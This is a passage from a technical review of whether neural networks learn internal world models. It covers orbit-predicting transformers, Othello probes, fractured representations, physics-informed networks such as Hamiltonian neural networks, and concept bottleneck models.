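In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them. The experiment follows the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, which also accounts for much else.

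They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token in the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999). Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position.

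In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small data sets whose outputs were simple functions of this state. It often produced similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in nearly identical states.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force itself. Newton's law gives its size as

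F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers provided the true force for 1% of the points in our own solar system, and the network's predictions for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in a larger collection of about 10,000 solar systems, and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions.

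The formulas were nonsensical, and each of the five samples of solar systems produced a different one. In one sample the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a very simple oracle that based each prediction on the two training points with the most similar true states.

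The odd formulas probably reflect inconsistent predictions, and there is no evidence that the network computes a double cosine. The search could combine only a few operations, such as sines, exponentials and multiplication, and it had to return a formula even if no simple law fitted.

Another objection is that a network could predict the orbits perfectly without encoding a planet's mass, which affects the force but has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun. The researchers partly dealt with this by including two labelled points from every test system in the training data, so that only the distance had to vary within a system. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range, where both masses affect the visible motion. This network also showed a poor inductive bias towards the Newtonian state, and its force formula was again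 wrong.

The failure is therefore real for this network, but it does not show that transformers cannot learn Newtonian mechanics. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) obtained a Newtonian model by shortening the network's context to two past steps.

### Results on a line and on the Othello board

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to two worlds with a finite number of states: Othello and what they call a lattice, a line of up to five positions on which an agent moves left, moves right or stays put. They compared transformers with older recurrent networks (RNN and LSTM), which pass a running summary from each step to the next, and with Mamba and Mamba-2, newer designs that also keep a running summary.

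After being trained to predict the next move, every network ranked a legal move first in more than 99% of cases in both worlds. The table gives their scores on the inductive bias probe, with five positions on the line.

| Network | Line: respects state | Line: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
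| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the line, scores were high with two positions and fell as the number of positions rose, and the transformer did worst. In Othello, training the transformer to predict moves did not improve its scores. An untrained copy with random parameters scored 0.71 for respecting state and 0.84 for distinguishing it.

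However, the same training helped a great deal with a natural task, saying which colour had more discs on the board. After fine-tuning, the transformer that had learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, against 75% for one starting from random parameters. One likely reason the results differ between tasks is that coin-toss labels treat two boards that differ by a single disc as unrelated. A network that encodes the board square by square will tend to give such boards the same answer, which lowers its score for distinguishing state but helps it count discs. A network with a low score may therefore still have information about the board.

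The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples, the transformer scored 0.86 for respecting state and 0.36 for distinguishing it. With 500 examples, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. Vafa and colleagues report that networks that scored better on the probe also did better on the natural tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but they compared only a handful of networks. The probe is more useful for finding which states a network confuses than for giving it a single score.

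### Why training merges different boards

Vafa and colleagues found that the transformer was worse at distinguishing two different Othello boards when both had the same legal next moves. Its score for distinguishing state was 0.46 on those pairs and 0.63 on pairs with different legal next moves. All five networks showed a gap in the same direction, both in Othello and on the line.

In another test, a Mamba network fine-tuned to output the whole board produced many boards with discs of the wrong colour, but the legal moves on these boards often matched those on the true board exactly. The network had recovered enough of the board to determine the legal next moves.

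In a random game, telling apart two boards that allow the same moves does not help a network lower its penalty for predicting the next move. If both boards allow the same four moves, each move follows with probability 1/4, whichever board is present. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the move that occurs. Its average is lowest, at log 4 ≈ 1.39, when the network gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4, so the best prediction is the same for both boards.

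The difference may matter several moves later, when a disc of the other colour makes a new move legal. But a transformer has access to the whole list of moves at every step, so it can compute the missing detail when it becomes relevant.

This raises the opposite puzzle, which is why Othello-GPT represents squares that have no bearing on the next move at all. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, identify three ways in which prediction errors shape the network's activity after a given move:

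- Direct learning comes from the error on the very next move.
- Pre-caching comes from errors on later moves, because later steps can read the activity at this step.
- Circuit sharing arises because the same parameters operate at every step, so a computation that the network learns where it is useful also runs where it is not.

In one study, researchers trained an Othello network twice from the same starting point. They used the first run to find how the finished network encoded each square, and during the second they measured how much each of three sources of error pushed the network towards that encoding. For squares that did not affect the legal moves, the direct effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two effects were positive. Linear probes read these squares less accurately than squares that did affect the legal moves, though better than chance.

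This result also helps with a weakness in the evidence from the inductive bias probe. Boards that share their legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways, which could explain part of the gap in scores. Rofin and colleagues instead compared individual squares and traced the difference to the training signal, so networks do seem to neglect whatever does not affect the next move. A network can therefore lose a distinction that people care about because it rarely changes the next item in the data.

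### Fractured representations behind a perfect output

A network could also produce the right output for every possible input and still compute it in a disorganised way. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce this disorganisation, which they call a fractured entangled representation. The representation is fractured when the network uses several disconnected mechanisms for one concept, such as one way of adding for physics problems and another for calculus. It is entangled when mechanisms that should be independent affect each other, as when changing a person's hair colour in a generated image also changes the trees behind them.

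Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors "bred" pictures by choosing their favourites, which a program then altered slightly to produce offspring. A small network draws each picture by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, and the researchers could also draw each internal unit's activity as a picture.

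Researchers took a network that people had bred to produce a picture of a skull, and trained a second network with the same layers to produce the same picture. The second network started from random parameters and learned by gradient descent, the standard training method. The two skulls looked identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's units showed irregular patches, and the two sides did not match until the final layer.

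Changing a single parameter in the bred network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, whereas such changes in the trained network produced meaningless distortions. The researchers tested whether this difference came from looking along the wrong axes, as with size and colour after a rotation. It remained when they examined other axes and when they changed many parameters at once in random directions.

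The comparison shows that output alone cannot reveal how a network is organised, but it is much weaker evidence that large models have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues call their setting a toy domain and say they do not claim that all gradient descent must lead to this result. The bred skull also had an unusual history, because its ancestors had become symmetrical and face-like long before it looked like a skull. The trained network learned only one picture, so a general concept of symmetry would have helped it little. The researchers suggest that training on many skulls might produce such a concept.

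Their examples from larger models are suggestive at best. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, which could mean that it had a unified way of adding or only that its training covered more cases. An image generator from 2025 could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's, perhaps only because it had learned from few pictures of apes' hands.

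Othello-GPT provides better support. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis that found it updates its board through many narrow rules. One applies only when a player has just moved at A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied. So although its board is accurate and usable, even this network does not seem to use the general rule for trapping discs.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the disorganisation depends on the training setup. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the same kind of pictures and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others, which in one case cut the connections from 5,477 to 343. The remaining units were more symmetrical. To score a network, they changed each connection slightly and had a vision-language model judge whether the picture still showed the same object. Three standard ways of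 removing connections scored 0 on all three test pictures, while theirs always scored above 0. The result also depended on the number of layers, and the best number was different for each picture.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept gradient descent but added a second network that learns to compress the first network's internal activity. The first network gets a penalty when its activity is hard to compress, which encourages regular patterns. On a picture of a butterfly, this produced visibly more symmetrical units. They also trained a transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, a task on which networks typically memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the penalty, the transformer reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the steps it needed without the penalty. That figure counts only the transformer's steps,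 not the training the second network also needs. Still, this is the first sign that more regular internal activity can bring a measurable benefit, if only on a small arithmetic task.

### Tests on large language models

Almost all of this evidence comes from small networks that learned a single domain from scratch. A large language model has been trained on text about boards, maps and gravity in many contexts, so it may have learned distinctions that a single stream of moves or positions would not teach it. But it may also be able to state Newton's law yet not apply it to raw numbers.

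Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the force experiment on three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the full path of a planet around its sun and the size of the force at 10 of 450 points, and had to predict the other values without being told that they were forces. The masses are constant within one system, so the force depends only on the distance, and an inverse-square law gives every missing value from a single known one. Most of the predictions were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the results depend as much on whether a model identifies the problem as one about gravity as on whether it has a model of gravity. The researchers could not run the full probe because they could not fine-tune the companies' models and because repeating the test on many data sets would have been expensive.

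In the earlier taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about which of three people sits in which of three seats. GPT-4, now several generations old, solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it accepted the same further statements after both in only about a fifth of cases.

Probes of language models give mixed results too. An earlier study found that the latitude and longitude of named places can be predicted from Llama-2's internal activity. Garg shows that short letter sequences in the names predict much of this, with an R² of 0.61 for places around the world. The model's activity still accounts for most of what the letters leave unexplained, so the earlier finding stands at that scale. For places within New York City, the probes did no better than the letters.

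Behavioural tests show that language models have made clear progress in tracking a changing situation, such as which object is where after a series of moves. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and other small or old models got much worse after only two updates, while GPT-4o and the larger Llama 3 stayed reasonably accurate after more, especially when they wrote out their reasoning. An older study found no such ability in models trained purely on text, even at 175 billion parameters. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* reports it in models with fewer than a billion parameters, which did better than people on natural stories. These results make it hard to argue that next-word prediction teaches only surface patterns, but they do not show whether the models keep one consistent state or, like the taxi networks,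 get the right answers from an inconsistent one.

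## How much built-in structure does a network need to find physical laws?

Vafa and colleagues' transformer, which predicted orbits but not the force behind them, had no physics built into its design. Other researchers have built in some physics, ranging from most of classical mechanics to a limit on how much of the past the network can use. The networks that yielded a usable force all had built into them, in some form, the assumption that a body's present position and velocity are enough to determine how its motion changes next.

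### Bodies, forces and Newton's laws of motion

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, built in the most. They used a graph network, which works on a set of nodes and the edges that connect them. The nodes were 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons), and an edge joined each of the 465 pairs. The network predicts every body's acceleration in four steps:

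1. Each body i has one adjustable number, vᵢ, which stays the same throughout the data.
2. For each pair, a small neural network takes the two bodies' numbers and the displacement between them, and outputs a vector eᵢⱼ with three components.
3. The vector in the opposite direction is its negative, eⱼᵢ = −eᵢⱼ.
4. The model adds up the vectors acting on each body and divides by that body's number: aᵢ = (Σⱼ eᵢⱼ)/vᵢ.

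Step 3 is Newton's third law and step 4 is his second, F = ma. Together they make v act as mass and e as force. The data only have to determine the masses and the function in step 2, which is how the force depends on the masses and the displacement. The researchers set the Sun's v to 1, because doubling every mass and every force would leave all the accelerations unchanged. The third law also makes it possible to compare masses, because the Earth and the Moon pull on each other equally hard. If the Moon accelerates 81 times as much, it must have 1/81 of the Earth's mass.

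The training data were 30 years of positions at half-hour intervals from NASA's HORIZONS system, with three more years held back for testing. The positions are cleaner than raw telescope readings because HORIZONS computes them from gravitational models fitted to observations. The trained network predicted accelerations with a relative squared error of about 0.2%, but its simulated orbits drifted from the true ones after several months.

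The researchers then took out the function from step 2 and ran symbolic regression on 500 examples of its output. The search could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and it received the distance r as an extra input. Out of more than 100 million candidates, the formula with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was

**F** = −G m₁m₂ **r**/r³

where **r** is the displacement. The size of this force is Gm₁m₂/r², which is Newton's law. The formula predicted orbits better than the network it came from.

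The masses from the first stage were wrong by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the small neural network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies that barely affect their neighbours, such as Saturn's small moon Phoebe, because a body's mass can be inferred from the data only through its pull on others.

The method works partly because Lemos and colleagues designed the network so that one specific function had to be the force, which meant they could give that function to the symbolic search. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) notes that extracting a readable law from a graph network in this way also depends on limiting the number of components in each vector.

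### Three weaker assumptions

*From Kepler to Newton*, by Liu, Sanborn, Ganguli and Tolias, tests whether a network can find physical laws with much less built-in structure. They kept a general-purpose transformer, simplified the problem to one planet orbiting a fixed sun, and changed three things.

The first change concerned how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and treated each bin as a separate token. Each token's embedding started as 768 random numbers, so the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. It learned this only partly from the data. The best linear readout of position from the trained embeddings had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. The law of gravity depends on distance, which is hard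 to compute from such distorted positions. The paper concedes that a later layer could still have recovered the positions in a more complicated way.

In smaller tests on a sine wave, the share of the variation in position that the embeddings missed followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33/D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore multiplies the missing share by 2.5, and the network needs about 2.2 times as much data to make up for it. At larger scales, adding data helped less and less. The simplest remedy is to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as continuous numbers.

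With continuous coordinates, small errors grow when the network predicts a long path using its own predictions as inputs, and the simulated planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The second change addressed this by adding random noise to the past positions while still training the network to predict the correct next position, which teaches it to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a well-chosen noise level, continuous coordinates beat bins at every data size tested. Without noise, they could do worse than bins when there was a lot of data, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

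These two changes gave accurate predictions but not a Newtonian model. The third was to cut the context window, the number of past positions the network can use, from 100 to 2. Two positions are enough under Newton's law, because for a short time step Δt the next position is approximately

**r**ₙ₊₁ ≈ 2**r**ₙ − **r**ₙ₋₁ − (Δt)² GM **r**ₙ/rₙ³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun, whose mass is M. Suppose GM = 1, Δt = 0.2, and a planet on a circular orbit has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimal places.

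The researchers used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities inside the networks. The first was the size and components of the force. The second described the orbit as an ellipse, by its length, its width and a vector that gives its orientation and how stretched it is. The table shows the approximate R² of the best probes.

| Context window | Force | Ellipse | Prediction over many steps |
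|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

The network with the long window appears to fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done, while the network with the short window appears to compute a force. Windows of intermediate length gave intermediate results.

The ellipse-fitting network predicts better over long horizons, probably because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Choosing between the two networks by accuracy alone would therefore favour the one with the poorer representation of force. Ellipses should fit poorly in new situations, such as when a second large planet pulls the first off its ellipse, but the law of gravity would still apply. The paper speculates that a force-based network would generalise better in such cases.

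The probe results are also weaker evidence than a score of 0.999 suggests. Rearranging the formula above gives the force as a weighted sum of three successive positions, so a network that holds two of them and accurately predicts the third already nearly has a linear readout of the force. There was also no editing experiment, like the one that showed Othello-GPT using its board, to test whether the network uses the force. And because the sun's mass never changed, the network could not learn how force depends on mass, which Lemos and colleagues did recover.

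### Deriving motion from an energy function

A Hamiltonian neural network has a different piece of physics built in: some quantity, usually energy, stays constant as the system moves. In the nineteenth century, William Hamilton showed that a single function H(q, p) can determine the motion of such a system. Here q is position, p is momentum (mass times velocity), and

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

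The symbol ∂H/∂p means the rate at which H changes when only p changes. For a weight on a spring, with mass and stiffness both equal to 1, the energy is H = q²/2 + p²/2. Hamilton's equations give dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q. If someone pulls the weight out to q = 1 and lets go, its momentum initially changes at a rate of −1, so the weight moves back towards the centre.

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, trained a network to output H instead of the motion. The software differentiates this output with respect to q and p, and training adjusts the network until the derivatives match the observed motion. Nobody has to supply the energy. Whatever function the network learns, the equations keep it constant:

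dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

On a simulated spring without friction, the Hamiltonian network and an ordinary one predicted the motion at a single instant about equally well, with test errors of 0.036 and 0.037. When the researchers used them to simulate the motion over time, the mean squared error in energy was 0.17 for the ordinary network and 0.00038 for the Hamiltonian one. The gap was much smaller for a pendulum, with errors of 0.042 for the ordinary network and 0.025 for the Hamiltonian one. When two bodies orbited each other, the ordinary network's path diverged completely after one orbit, while the Hamiltonian network accumulated only a small error. Neither network predicted the motion of three bodies well.

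Later work confirms the advantage on simple systems but disputes the reason for it. *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics* (2026) ran both kinds of network with the same numerical method, and by the end of a long simulation the ordinary network's energy had drifted 42 times as far as the Hamiltonian network's. In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested each built-in assumption separately on pendulums with several links. They closed most of the gap by giving an ordinary network just one assumption, that position changes at the rate given by velocity, so it had to learn only the acceleration. Using a training penalty to push an ordinary network towards Hamiltonian structure brought no real benefit.

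Gruver and colleagues also found that, for a given prediction error, Hamiltonian networks conserved the true energy no better than ordinary ones. A Hamiltonian network conserves the Hamiltonian it has learned, which may differ from the true energy. The Hamiltonian form still had an advantage in systems described by joint angles, where the energy is a much simpler function than the equations of motion.

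The two studies of orbits also relied on the assumption that mattered most. Lemos and colleagues built it in through F = ma, and *From Kepler to Newton* encouraged it by limiting the network to two positions.

### When the built-in assumption is false

Friction violates the Hamiltonian assumption that the energy, H, is conserved. A damped pendulum comes to rest at the same point from any nearby start. Bao (2026) points out in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* that any continuous quantity that stays constant along every such path must have the same value on all of them. But if H is the same everywhere, its derivatives are zero and the network predicts no motion. A Hamiltonian network that receives only position and momentum therefore cannot fit the data, however much there is.

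In *Dissipative Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Sosanya and Greydanus (2022) tested a Hamiltonian network on a heavily damped spring. Its test error was 0.63, against 0.0001 for an ordinary network. The disadvantage is smaller when friction is slight. On readings from a real pendulum, Greydanus and colleagues' original Hamiltonian network had an error of 0.0060, against 0.0022 for an ordinary one. Gruver and colleagues tested the networks on simulated robots, which have motors and touch the ground. The Hamiltonian networks did worse than ordinary ones on every robot. The network with only the assumption about velocity did much better than both kinds.

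Sosanya and Greydanus's remedy is to learn a second function, D, for the energy loss:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p + ∂D/∂q

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q + ∂D/∂p

This reduced the error on the damped spring to 0.00006. It also separated friction from the rest of the motion. After training the network at one level of friction, the researchers could halve or double D and get paths close to the true ones for half or double the friction. An ordinary network has no separate part for friction to scale.

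What a network learns about a system with friction also depends on the variables it receives. In *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System* (2026), a network given ordinary momentum but not time learned roughly the kinetic plus potential energy of a damped system, which is not the system's true Hamiltonian.

### What designers have to know in advance

*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (Wang, Priye and colleagues, 2026) lists what the designer supplies and what the data determine. Its models add a component for energy loss to a core similar to a Hamiltonian network. In a simulation of charged particles, one model fitted a loss rate of 0.000012 where energy was conserved, and 0.481 where the true rate was 0.5. So designers must allow for friction, but they don't need to know whether it is present. The drawback is that this component cannot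 represent a gain in energy.

They also tested whether the models could predict what would happen if a physical constant changed. They had built into one model the fact that gravity's effect on a simulated fluid is proportional to its strength. When they raised gravity from 1.0 to 1.5, a value absent from training, that model's error remained close to zero, while models without this information failed. But when they changed an exponent in the fluid's pressure law, whose role they had not specified, the model's error was about a billion times its usual level. A model that was given the exponent's role succeeded.

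More data from the same range cannot determine what happens outside it, which is the identifiability problem again. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary networks with up to 100 million parameters did not reliably predict the effect of reversing a particle's charge, but they describe their results on scale as inconclusive. They also say their work is "not unsupervised law discovery".

Programs that search directly for equations also start from some physics. *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) recovers the law of gravitation, but first uses Newton's second law to compute the force from the observed motion. *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues, 2026) assumes less. Its method recovered an inverse-square force from the positions of 308 asteroids over 30 years, without a fixed list of possible terms, but it still assumes that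 the law is a differential equation.

The assumptions in *From Kepler to Newton* are the most general of these. Someone studying an unfamiliar system could reasonably assume that nearby positions are similar and that small errors should not ruin a prediction. The two-step window is harder to justify without knowing the answer. The researchers chose it because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two positions, and they would have chosen a longer window if they had gone by prediction error. A short window would also be a mistake if something important were hidden. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from decades of irregularities in Uranus's orbit, which no pair of successive positions could have revealed.

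### Quantities nobody thought to look for

*From Kepler to Newton* also acknowledges that probing is limited because a researcher has to choose in advance what to look for. The force and the ellipse were obvious candidates because Newton and Kepler had already described them. If a network predicted orbits using other quantities, both probes might score poorly without showing what those quantities were. Researchers looking for an unknown law would have no list of candidates to test.

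Bao's study partly avoids this problem. He trained a version of Dreamer's world model, with no physics built in, on video of a pendulum, and then searched its internal state for any quantity that stays constant along a path but differs between paths. The search used no measurements of angle, speed or energy. In three trained models it found a quantity whose correlation with the true energy was between 0.967 and 0.975. Models trained on a damped pendulum contained nothing comparable.

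Six untrained models with random parameters gave correlations between 0.17 and 0.91, so a high correlation alone is weak evidence of learning. Bao therefore also tested whether the trained models' predictions depended on the energy-like quantity. It drifted when the models ran forward on their own, and correcting the drift reduced their prediction error by 2.9% to 3.5%. Random corrections usually made the predictions worse, but in one of the three models several of them worked better than the energy-like correction. The search only covers conserved quantities, so it could not have found a force, which changes as the pendulum swings.

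## How can a list of concepts or an existing ontology be built into a network?

Radiologists and cell biologists have agreed vocabularies to give a network, though rarely an equation such as the physicist's F = ma. These vocabularies range from a ten-item checklist for knee x-rays to databases that arrange thousands of cellular processes in a hierarchy. Researchers have built them into a middle layer of the network, into the pattern of connections between its neurons, and into rules that its outputs must satisfy.

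### Training a concept bottleneck

Koh and colleagues turned ordinary image networks into concept bottleneck models by resizing one layer to exactly one unit per concept, which makes the layers up to that point φ and the rest the inference layer g. They then trained on two losses, a loss being the measure of error that training reduces. The task loss compares the final answer with the true label y, and the concept loss compares each unit with the true value cⱼ of its concept:

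total loss = L_task(g(φ(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_concept(φⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The weight λ sets how much the concepts count. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training fits φ to the concept labels and, separately, fits g to the true concepts and answers. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits φ first and then fits g to φ's predictions, so g can allow for φ's typical mistakes.
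- Joint training fits both parts together on the total loss, so the network can also adjust its version of the concepts to improve the answers.

With λ at zero, joint training ignores the concepts and gives an ordinary network. As λ grows, it approaches sequential training.

The table shows the errors on the two main tasks, grading arthritis from 0 to 3 and telling apart 200 species of bird. The last column comes from a separate experiment. For training, the researchers pasted each species onto one kind of background, such as robins against the sky, and they shuffled the backgrounds for the test.

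| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Wrong bird species | Wrong species, shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce performance. This is a favourable case because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade, so the list leaves out little that matters. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points, and joint training recovered most of the gap. The bottleneck models did better with shuffled backgrounds because many species share a concept such as "black wing". The concept therefore appeared against many backgrounds in training, even though each species appeared against only one.

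Koh and colleagues also worked out a simplified linear case that suggests when a bottleneck should help. Suppose the input has d numbers and there are k concepts, with noise of variance σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the answer. With a large training set, the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck, as a fraction of that of a direct model, is at most

((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²)/(σ_Y² + σ_C²)

If there are 100 input numbers per concept and the concept noise has a tenth of the variance of the answer noise, the fraction is 0.11/1.1 = 0.1. The best case is therefore a short list of concepts that people can label cleanly. The bird labels were too noisy to use unchanged, so the researchers cleaned them by majority vote. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labeled every crow as having black wings.

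### Correcting a concept by hand

Suppose a model has to tell a black-billed cuckoo from a yellow-billed one using two concepts, c₁ for "bill is black" and c₂ for "wing is reddish". Its inference layer computes a score

s = 3c₁ − 2c₂ − 0.5

and converts it into a probability of "black-billed", 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The bill is in bright light, so φ outputs c₁ = 0.2, along with c₂ = 0.3. The score is 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.5, the probability is 0.38, and the model answers "yellow-billed". A birdwatcher who can see that the bill is black changes c₁ to 1. The score becomes 3 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.9, the probability rises to 0.87, and the answer changes. The birdwatcher did not need to know the species.

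In the experiments, a program stood in for the expert by looking up the true values. Corrections reduced the errors on both tasks, though on the birds the program had to correct several groups of concepts before the errors fell much, partly because it chose the groups in random order. The bird results are optimistic because they depend on the expert never misreading a concept and on all birds of a species looking alike.

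The training method mattered more for corrections than for ordinary accuracy. On the x-rays, the independent bottleneck was slightly worse than the others before any correction but the best after all ten concepts were corrected, because its inference layer had learned from true values. A joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse when the researchers corrected it. Its units had drifted from the concepts they were named after, so its inference layer had learned to use values that differed from the true ones.

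Correcting concepts in classification also poses a practical problem. The inference layer of the joint bird model takes raw scores as input, which can be any size, and no particular score means "true". To mark a concept as true, Koh and colleagues substituted the 95th-percentile score from the training data. When they fed the layer probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error before correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They also found that corrections helped less when the knee model had a linear inference layer, and could not explain why.

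When someone corrects a concept, the change in the model's prediction does not show what would happen if that feature changed in the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can make its arthritis grade more accurate, but reducing the swelling would not treat the disease.

### When the list is incomplete

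A side channel can make up for concepts missing from the list, but it may also carry the listed ones, which makes them harder to correct. Koh and colleagues suggested training the channel to prevent this but did not test the idea.

Concept embedding models, which date from 2022, widen each concept instead. For every concept the network computes two lists of numbers from the image, v⁺ for "true" and v⁻ for "false", and a probability p that the concept is true. The inference layer receives the blend

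p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

If a birdwatcher confirms that the bill is black, p becomes 1 and the layer receives only v⁺. Because v⁺ contains many numbers, it can also encode details that nobody listed, such as the curve of the bill, which helps the model stay accurate when the list is short. However, a person can read p but not v⁺. The extra numbers could encode the species itself, which is a form of concept leakage.

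Other methods add concepts to the list. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) describe two in *ANYBOTTLE*. One adds new trainable entries where the existing concepts explain a class poorly. The other keeps adding candidate concepts until doing so no longer makes a side channel less important.

### Concepts without expert labels

The main obstacle to wider use has been the work of labelling every concept in every training image. Many recent bottlenecks therefore get the labels from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, by asking it questions such as whether the object is orange. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports that these bottlenecks match or beat hand-labelled ones on the final task, but that their concepts are less accurate. Inaccurate concepts defeat much of the purpose of a bottleneck, because a user who reads "orange" for a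 red apple can't trust the explanation or easily correct it.

The compromise combines a vision-language model with some expert labels. The model represents each image as a point in a space where similar images lie close together. An expert labels the concepts in a small share of the images. For each concept, a statistical method called a Gaussian process then estimates its value in any other image from the labelled images nearby. It also estimates how uncertain each value is, which helps decide which labels to ask the expert for next. With expert labels on as little as 1% of the data, the estimated concept values were more accurate than those from a vision-language model alone.

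Stammer and colleagues use no concept labels. They start with a sparse autoencoder that turns an image network's activity into a pool of unnamed patterns, only a few of which are active at once. They also train an ordinary classifier as a teacher. In each round, the method finds the images on which the bottleneck and the teacher disagree most, looks for parts of those images that the teacher uses and the bottleneck does not, and adds to the bottleneck the pattern that best accounts for the difference. On six image and two text data sets, the resulting model stayed close to the teacher's accuracy with fewer concepts than other label-free methods.

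This method names its concepts last, when only a few dozen remain. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the names, and warn that a well-named concept may be tracking a coincidence in the data. The network forms the concepts itself, and the names are hypotheses about what they represent. Koh and colleagues' units had names from the start, and training pushed each unit to match its name. So by 2026, building a list of concepts into a network no longer depends on experts having labelled the images, but without those labels there is much less assurance that the names are right.

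### Networks wired like a cell

The Gene Ontology, a large vocabulary used by biologists, arranges biological processes in a hierarchy. For example, nucleotide-excision repair is a kind of DNA repair, which is a kind of DNA metabolism. In *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell*, Ma and colleagues (2018) used a hierarchy of 2,526 subsystems to decide which neurons could connect in DCell, a network that predicts how well a yeast cell grows when some of its genes are disrupted.

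Each term in the ontology becomes a group of neurons. In DCell, a model built by the Ideker Lab, the group for DNA repair receives input only from the groups for its subprocesses and sends output only to the groups for the broader processes it belongs to. Genes are the input at the bottom of the network, and a single neuron at the top outputs the cell's growth. A term needs several neurons because one number can rarely describe the condition of a whole subsystem. The groups range from 20 to 1,075 neurons, according to *Modeling Structure in a Cell*, a set of notes on the model. The lab calls this a visible neural network because each group of neurons corresponds to a part of the cell.

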